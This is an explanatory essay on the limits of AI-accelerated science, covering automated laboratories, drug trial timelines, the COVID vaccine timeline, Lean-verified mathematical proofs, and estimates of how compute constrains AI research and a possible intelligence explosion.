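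Adapting a self-driving laboratory to a new kind of experiment usually takes specialist engineers. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system designed to automate this work. The system builds a digital copy of the laboratory, practises the robots' movements in it and then refines them on the real machines. It set up an experiment with 96 samples and 19 robotic stages to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. Researchers still set the goal and approved the plans.

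Investors expect much more. Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to build AI-run laboratories for physics and chemistry, and Lila Sciences raised more than $500 million for similar work, mostly in biology and materials. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. This funding will pay for many experiments, but it is not yet evidence of what they will find.

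### What automation shortens and what it leaves alone

An experiment's test time includes the process being studied, plus preparation, waiting for instruments, analysis and deciding what to do next. Automation mainly shortens these other steps. Suppose they take people six days per cycle and machines four hours. The benefit then depends on how long the process itself takes.

| Reaction or growth time | Cycle with people | Cycle with machines | Speedup |
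|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 days | 5 hours | 29 times |
| 20 hours | 7 days | 1 day | 7 times |
| 30 days | 36 days | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 2 years and 6 days | 2 years and 4 hours | 1.008 times |

Amdahl's law applies here too, because nobody can speed up the reaction itself. A chemist who studies fast reactions would gain a lot, while a biologist who studies ageing in mice would gain very little.

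The Ginkgo experiment was much closer to the top of the table than its six-month length suggests. Its six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, about 3% of the six months. Even if the robots had to incubate each round's plates in several batches, most of the time went to work such as sourcing ingredients and improving the procedure. The last three rounds took only two months. A team that had everything ready at the start might have finished in a few weeks without speeding up the biology.

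Automated laboratories also have queues. When Ginkgo's was busy, plates that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30. The quantum dot samples had to spend eight hours at 60 °C no matter how well the robots handled them. Robots can process more samples during those hours, which helps if the experiments don't depend on each other.

Choosing tests well saves time differently, by reducing the number of cycles. CAMEO, a system developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched 177 mixtures of three elements for a better computer-memory material. It found one in 10 hours, after 19 rounds of measurement. Measuring every mixture would have taken about 90 hours.

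AI can also help people avoid unnecessary experiments. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes immunologists who showed GPT-5 Pro their data on human T cells, a type of immune cell. Within minutes it suggested an explanation they had missed, along with experiments to distinguish it from the alternatives. The immunologists thought this made them less likely to waste many months on unnecessary tests. That is their impression from a single case, and nobody checked it by repeating the project without the model.

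*AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* discusses automation for protein design laboratories that are moving from monthly rounds of design and testing to weekly or even daily ones. This faster pace works for proteins that a laboratory can make and test in a dish. According to *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, early autonomous systems have succeeded at narrow tasks such as improving an enzyme, and the next step is to engineer whole cells. Cells are harder to engineer because they have to grow, and because a change that improves one part of a cell may harm another.

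### What laboratories know but do not write down

Experienced scientists rely heavily on tacit knowledge. They may know that a certain supplier's powder behaves oddly, or that a result looks too clean to be right, without having put it in a paper. Even when scientists record their work, they leave things out. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Airalogy*, give the example of a drug test recorded as "C: HeLa, D: Compound A, I: 45". The note gives the cells and the drug but not the dose. A reader could also take "I" to mean the initial number of cells, when it meant inhibition.

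For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists and other researchers who do hands-on work in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and the study of wild primates. Most used AI at their desks, for programming or planning, and rarely anywhere else.

The researchers worried most about mistakes that would waste months of work or scarce equipment time. One neuroscientist spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building tiny devices to record from their brains, then performs surgery that can last 8 to 16 hours. If bad advice from an AI killed a rat, months of work would be lost. A fusion researcher may get only ten chances to use a shared laser. Some researchers couldn't ask an AI for help in their clean rooms, which ban phones and laptops.

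Others doubted that AI could match their skills. A primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and finds recognition software much worse at it. A robotics student couldn't describe a robot's faulty movement well enough for ChatGPT to diagnose it. A scientist who works with fragile clusters of brain cells pointed out that even dropping a pipette leads to many small decisions, such as whether to put down what you are holding, replace the pipette or change your gloves.

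These interviews show where AI was hard to use, but they don't show that it will always fail there. Most of the 12 researchers had chatbots in mind, and the sample leaned towards students and others early in their careers. Hou and colleagues could not watch the most delicate work. Some of the problems disappear in a laboratory designed for machines. A robot that never picks up a handheld pipette doesn't need to know what to do when one falls. One researcher complained that AI can't connect the different stations of a laboratory, but in Ginkgo's laboratory, software moves plates between instruments. Surgery on a rat is much harder to redesign for machines.

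*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested more directly whether AI advice helps people who lack laboratory skills. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This fits the view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial tested beginners working by hand, so it provides little evidence about experienced scientists or robots.

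Newer models still make many mistakes when they plan laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI systems can design pieces of DNA and write procedures for assembling them. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, passed between 27% and 43% of attempts, depending on the kind of task.

### Are AI scientists built for discovery?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the way developers train AI systems makes them unsuited to discovering things alone, so the problem is not only a lack of skill or equipment. They accept that these systems are already useful as "co-scientists", with people doing at least part of the work.

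Part of their case is that language models learn from published papers, which leave out tacit knowledge and most failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on a laboratory's unpublished failures predicted the right conditions for making new crystals more accurately than experienced chemists did. The study supports their point that failures matter, but it also suggests that models can learn from failures if they are given the data. A self-driving laboratory records every failure automatically, and GPT-5 received the results of thousands of poor mixtures from Ginkgo's robots.

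They also argue that training models to give answers people like pushes the models towards the same conventional ideas. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers were very similar. If this holds more generally, a thousand copies of a model would produce many versions of the same few guesses, and a laboratory could test them all at once and still miss the correct hypothesis.

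Someone still has to decide which problem to work on and what counts as success. A battery material needs to conduct ions well, but it also has to be stable, cheap and possible to manufacture. Software can search for whichever property people specify, though it may optimise the one that is easiest to measure. The Ginkgo experiment had an unusually clear goal, measured in dollars per gram, but that goal didn't cover whether the mixture would work for other proteins.

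*Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of self-driving laboratories. When a result is unexpected, most of these laboratories adjust the settings and try again, whereas a scientist might ask whether the hypothesis was wrong. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern from a metal alloy that the accepted theory of crystals said was impossible. He took the pattern seriously, and the discovery won him a Nobel Prize. Software designed only to improve a measured result would not be set up to question the theory.

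King agrees that no existing system matches a first-rate scientist and that current ones rarely invent new instruments or rethink their basic concepts. But he sees this mainly as a problem of combining parts that already work, and he thinks the field is ahead of schedule for its goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He developed Adam and Eve, so he has reason to be optimistic. Bisht and colleagues do not rule out the goal, but they expect it to require changes in how AI systems learn, such as training them on scientific simulations and having them keep track of their beliefs through a long investigation.

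### Why medicine is slow

Medicine combines nearly all of these difficulties. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the field's tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A new drug typically spends three to six years in laboratory and animal studies before it is given to a person. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, analysed how drugs in human trials fared between 2011 and 2020.

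| Stage | Average time | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: is it safe in a small group? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages add up to 10.5 years. Multiplying the shares shows that only about 8 in every 100 drugs that entered Phase 1 reached patients.

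AI could shorten the laboratory work or improve a drug's odds in trials. If five years of laboratory and animal studies shrank to one and a half, the whole process would still take 12 years, down from 15.5. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase 2, about 16 drugs in 100 would reach patients instead of 8, but each successful drug would take as long to arrive as it does now.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

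The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to selecting a drug candidate. In a Phase 2 trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. The trial took more than a year, although no patient was treated for more than 12 weeks.

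Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Its developers found it by combining machine learning with software that simulates how molecules attach to proteins, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how much credit the simulations get relative to the machine learning.

Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo in 2023. Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to pick a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it in 2025 after longer treatment failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

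Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trial results through 2023. Of 24 drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate of half. In Phase 2, only 4 of 10 did. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%, so it may be no better than the usual 29%. The pattern would make sense if AI were good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not yet at predicting which ones would help patients. That prediction is hard because cells and animals are often poor guides to human disease, and no one has the data to replace them.

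### What the pandemic showed

The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development shows how much of the usual delay comes from money, recruitment and rules. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 10–11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, the final trals of both the Moderna and the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began in July, and Britain authorised Pfizer's on 2 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

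Governments paid for doses in advance, so companies could build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed the data as it came in. Pfizer recruited more than 40,000 volunteers in about four months. Nobody could have designed a vaccine in two days without years of earlier research into mRNA and related coronaviruses.

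Faster design would have saved almost nothing, since it took two days out of nearly eleven months. Biology set a minimum for the rest. Pfizer's volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The trial also had to wait for people to catch the virus. Among roughly 18,000 people in each group, 162 fell ill after the placebo and 8 after the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented

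1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

of cases. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to see as many cases.

Most diseases develop far more slowly than COVID-19. The final trial of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, took two years to recruit about 1,800 people, and each then spent 18 months on the drug or a placebo. If it had recruited as quickly as the 2020 vaccine trials, it might have finished almost two years sooner. It would still have needed 18 months of follow-up, because people with early Alzheimer's decline so slowly that a shorter trial could easily have missed the difference between the drug and the placebo.

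Sometimes doctors can measure an early sign instead of waiting for the disease itself. Researchers testing HIV drugs once had to count deaths and serious infections, but now they measure the amount of virus in the blood, which can show within months whether a drug works. However, an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent sudden deaths. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

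## Are mathematics, software and AI research free of these limits?

Mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments, such as studies of aging in mice. A proof is a series of steps, and a computer can check each one almost instantly. In 2026, AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine and materials science, as we would expect if slow experiments are what hold those two fields back.

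### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, it states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes up to x, written P(x), can stray from the standard estimate, L(x). For every x from 2,657 upwards,

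|P(x) − L(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π.

For x = 10¹² the limit is about 1.1 million. There are 37.6 billion primes up to that point, and the estimate is off by only 38,263.

Calculating examples could never have settled the question, because there are infinitely many zeros. Computers had already checked more than 12 trillion without finding an exception, but a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. L(x) is too high for every x at which anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x. The first such x is probably near 10³¹⁶.

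Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

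Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran another set of checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed, and that an independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. A version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and also passed.

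People took longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that explained part of the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but it still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

### What exact checking saves

Errors build up quickly in a long argument. If an AI system gets each step of a proof right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step at once and the system tries again, 100 correct steps take about 111 attempts on average. Checking those attempts takes less than two minutes at one second each, but would take more than nine years if each check took a month, like a short animal study.

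Human referees are slower and less certain than Lean. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. The referees spent years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales and his colleagues finished a computer check in 2014. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which describes how AI translated another famous proof into Lean, predicts that such translations will make new results easier to evaluate.

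Exact checking also helps with training, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Reed's worry that a test only stands in for the real task hardly applies here, because a correct Lean proof is what mathematicians wanted. The system can still prove a slightly different theorem from the one intended, which is why the Lean community compared the statements carefully.

Mathematics has limits of its own, but they have nothing to do with bodies or the speed of natural processes. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question about whole numbers. Some theorems also have no proof short enough for any computer to write down.

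### Fifty calculations in physics

Physics is a harder case, because a physicist can calculate correctly from a theory that is false. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems because each extends a known result with known techniques. Astra still solved 46 without internet access, so it had apparently memorised much of the research literature. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the human experts had made the mistakes.

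One problem was to calculate how often axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, would turn into light inside a solid, given an assumed strength for their interaction with light. The rate is proportional to the square of that strength, so if the true strength is a tenth of the assumed one, a detector will record a hundredth as many events. If axions do not exist, it will record none. Astra could calculate what each possibility implies, but finding out which one is true requires a detector.

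The only problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher trying to find the physics behind slightly imprecise data. No other system solved the problem either. But it was a single problem, and the expected answer depended on a loose reading of the question, so the failure is weak evidence about AI's ability to find laws.

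Before physicists can calculate a definite answer, they have to build a theory, choose a good question and turn it into something calculable. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI systems tend to pick problems that people find dull and are bad at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. The researchers could not quantify these impressions, and they knew of no breakthrough in theoretical physics that an AI system had led by itself.

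AI systems have solved famous problems about the equations of physics. Chandra and colleagues mention OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of flowing fluids, can break down in a finite time. Real water has no such breakdown, because it consists of molecules, and the equations stop applying at that scale. The proof is a discovery about the equations, and physicists would still need experiments or another theory to learn what real fluids do when the equations fail.

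### Testing software

Testing most software falls between checking a proof and running a physical experiment. A programmer can test a sorting program on a million lists in seconds, or prove that it will sort every possible list. A program that manages a hospital's appointments also has to suit the people who use it, and some faults may appear only after weeks of use or when thousands of patients log in at once. Engineers can catch many faults early by simulating heavy traffic and speeding up the program's clock, but only in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

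AI models are software too, but nobody can prove in advance that a new training method will produce a better model. Researchers have to train a model with it and measure the result. That makes AI research an experimental science, although its experiments run on computers. The time a training run takes is

time = C / (n × s × u),

where C is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can do per second, and u is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that. It lasts 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million. An experiment a thousandth the size would take about three days on 1,000 chips.

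Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Training consists of many small updates, and each one starts from the network that the previous one produced. Engineers can divide the work within an update among more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data.

Before the results of late 2026, the research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers about what slowed them down. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments took to run. If they were right, an assistant that wrote their code instantly would mostly have let them start experiments sooner, without making the experiments any faster.

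AI research can also run short of computing for several purposes at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computing used for experiments, for training the final model and for running AI systems as researchers. If a company has a fixed number of chips, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for testing those researchers' ideas. A company of human researchers does not face this trade-off.

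The philosopher David Thorstad argues that bottlenecks count against an intelligence explosion. Better AI depends on algorithms, chips, data and energy, and if one is hard to improve, it can hold back the rest. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

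Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that progress could keep accelerating indefinitely, but it is less useful for predicting the next few years because it does not show how soon a bottleneck will matter. AI might also increase the amount of research far more than 18-fold, which would outweigh that kind of slowdown for a while.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much a shortage of computing would hold back AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing (σ). If σ is above 1, enough good thinking can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research.

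Their method uses prices. When wages rise compared with the price of computing, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per researcher. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will not. In the model,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is the computing used for research, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing. Suppose that wages double compared with the price of computing. If σ is 2.58, computing per person rises about sixfold, because 2^2.58 ≈ 6. If σ is 0, it stays the same.

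Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then considered that AI companies might have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones. Those models had grown enormously, so the same amount of computing could run far fewer such tests. When they measured research computing by the number of these large experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

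The two estimates differ so much because computing became far cheaper relative to wages, while a single large experiment became more expensive. The estimate of 2.58 is the better guide if experiments of a fixed size stay informative, and the estimate near zero is better if useful experiments must grow along with the best models. In either case, an AI system that was unusually good at predicting the behavior of large models from small ones would get more out of the same chips.

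Some improvements look worthless in a small test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that ran only small tests might discard the design. Davidson thinks this makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely, but only slightly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for such a bottleneck shaky and suggests that automated researchers might overcome it.

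Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

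The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.893 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the result as similar, but a value below 1 means the supply of chips would cap research. That cap could still be very high. In the economists' formula that combines intelligence and experiments, with equal weights, a σ of 0.893 allows research to go up to about 325 times as fast. Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore matters less than it first seems, at least for the next few years.

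### Twice as fast

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published more direct evidence from an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

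*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. Most of the tests had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

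METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most here.

Doubling overall progress probably requires much more than doubling research labour, because models improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If larger runs used to provide 40% of the improvement and have not sped up, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.67 ≈ 2).

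Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays the same. Labour must then rise about sevenfold for algorithms to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own guess is tenfold, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

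If Cotra is right, computing is already a serious bottleneck, since ten times as much labour has only doubled the rate of progress. Both sides of the debate can find support in that result, because the need to run experiments offset most of the gain in labour, but a doubling is still large enough to matter.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

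labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

With computing fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.5. If computing for experiments also triples, four times as much labour gives the same speedup. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra computing bought for experiments is taken into account. This is consistent with METR's finding about training computing, because a company can run many more small experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

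*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that computing serves customers, so the totals don't show how fast computing for experiments grew.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the world's best, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

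Those statements are consistent if companies use most of their computing for something other than the final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost only about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in that quarter. The rest can go to customers, experiments and AI researchers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

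One great advantage of AI research over biology is that its discoveries can speed up later experiments. A training method that needs half as much computing lets a company run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, whereas a discovery about ageing rarely makes the next mouse study shorter.

### Out of the data centre

If AI systems improved themselves into a superintelligence using existing chips, they could immediately help physical research by choosing better experiments, writing better simulations and running automated laboratories. A new algorithm can reach every suitable chip in the world within days, but new chips, power plants and robots take longer because someone has to build them.

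A modern chip takes about three months to make, in more than a thousand steps. If the chip has a design fault, the manufacturer may have to start again, so three faulty versions in a row would take up most of a year. Exact checking can prevent some of these delays by catching faults before the chip is made. In 1994 Intel discovered that its Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. It has since used mathematical proof to check the arithmetic in its designs. A superintelligence could extend such proofs to far more of a chip, but they cover only the chip's logic and cannot show whether a new manufacturing process will produce working transistors.

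Building factories and power plants usually takes years, although the times vary a great deal.

| What was built | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with 100,000 AI chips | xAI in Memphis, inside an existing factory building | 122 days |
| A chip factory | TSMC's first in Arizona, from the start of construction to mass production | about 3½ years |
| A nuclear reactor | Vogtle 3 in Georgia | about 10 years |

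Better planning could shorten some of these times. The reactor opened seven years late, and xAI saved time by putting its data centre in an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. But xAI built this quickly only because other companies had already built the factories that made its chips and turbines. A superintelligence that wanted ten times the world's supply of chips would soon use up the spare capacity in such factories.

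Even chips that companies have already designed take time to install. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, the forum commentator expects that most of a system Nvidia announced for 2027 won't be in place until 2029.

Robots could eventually build more robots, so how fast their numbers grow would depend on how long production takes to double. A company that makes 10,000 general-purpose robots a year would make about 10 million a year after ten years if its output doubled every year, or after two and a half years if it doubled every three months. A superintelligence might shorten the doubling time, for instance with designs that need fewer rare parts, but nobody knows how short it could become. Until there were enough robots, people would have to do much of the physical work under its direction.

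Some slow experiments could begin before a superintelligence exists. If a laboratory expects one in two years, it can start a two-year study of ageing mice now and have the results when the AI arrives. But today's researchers would have to guess which study the superintelligence will need.
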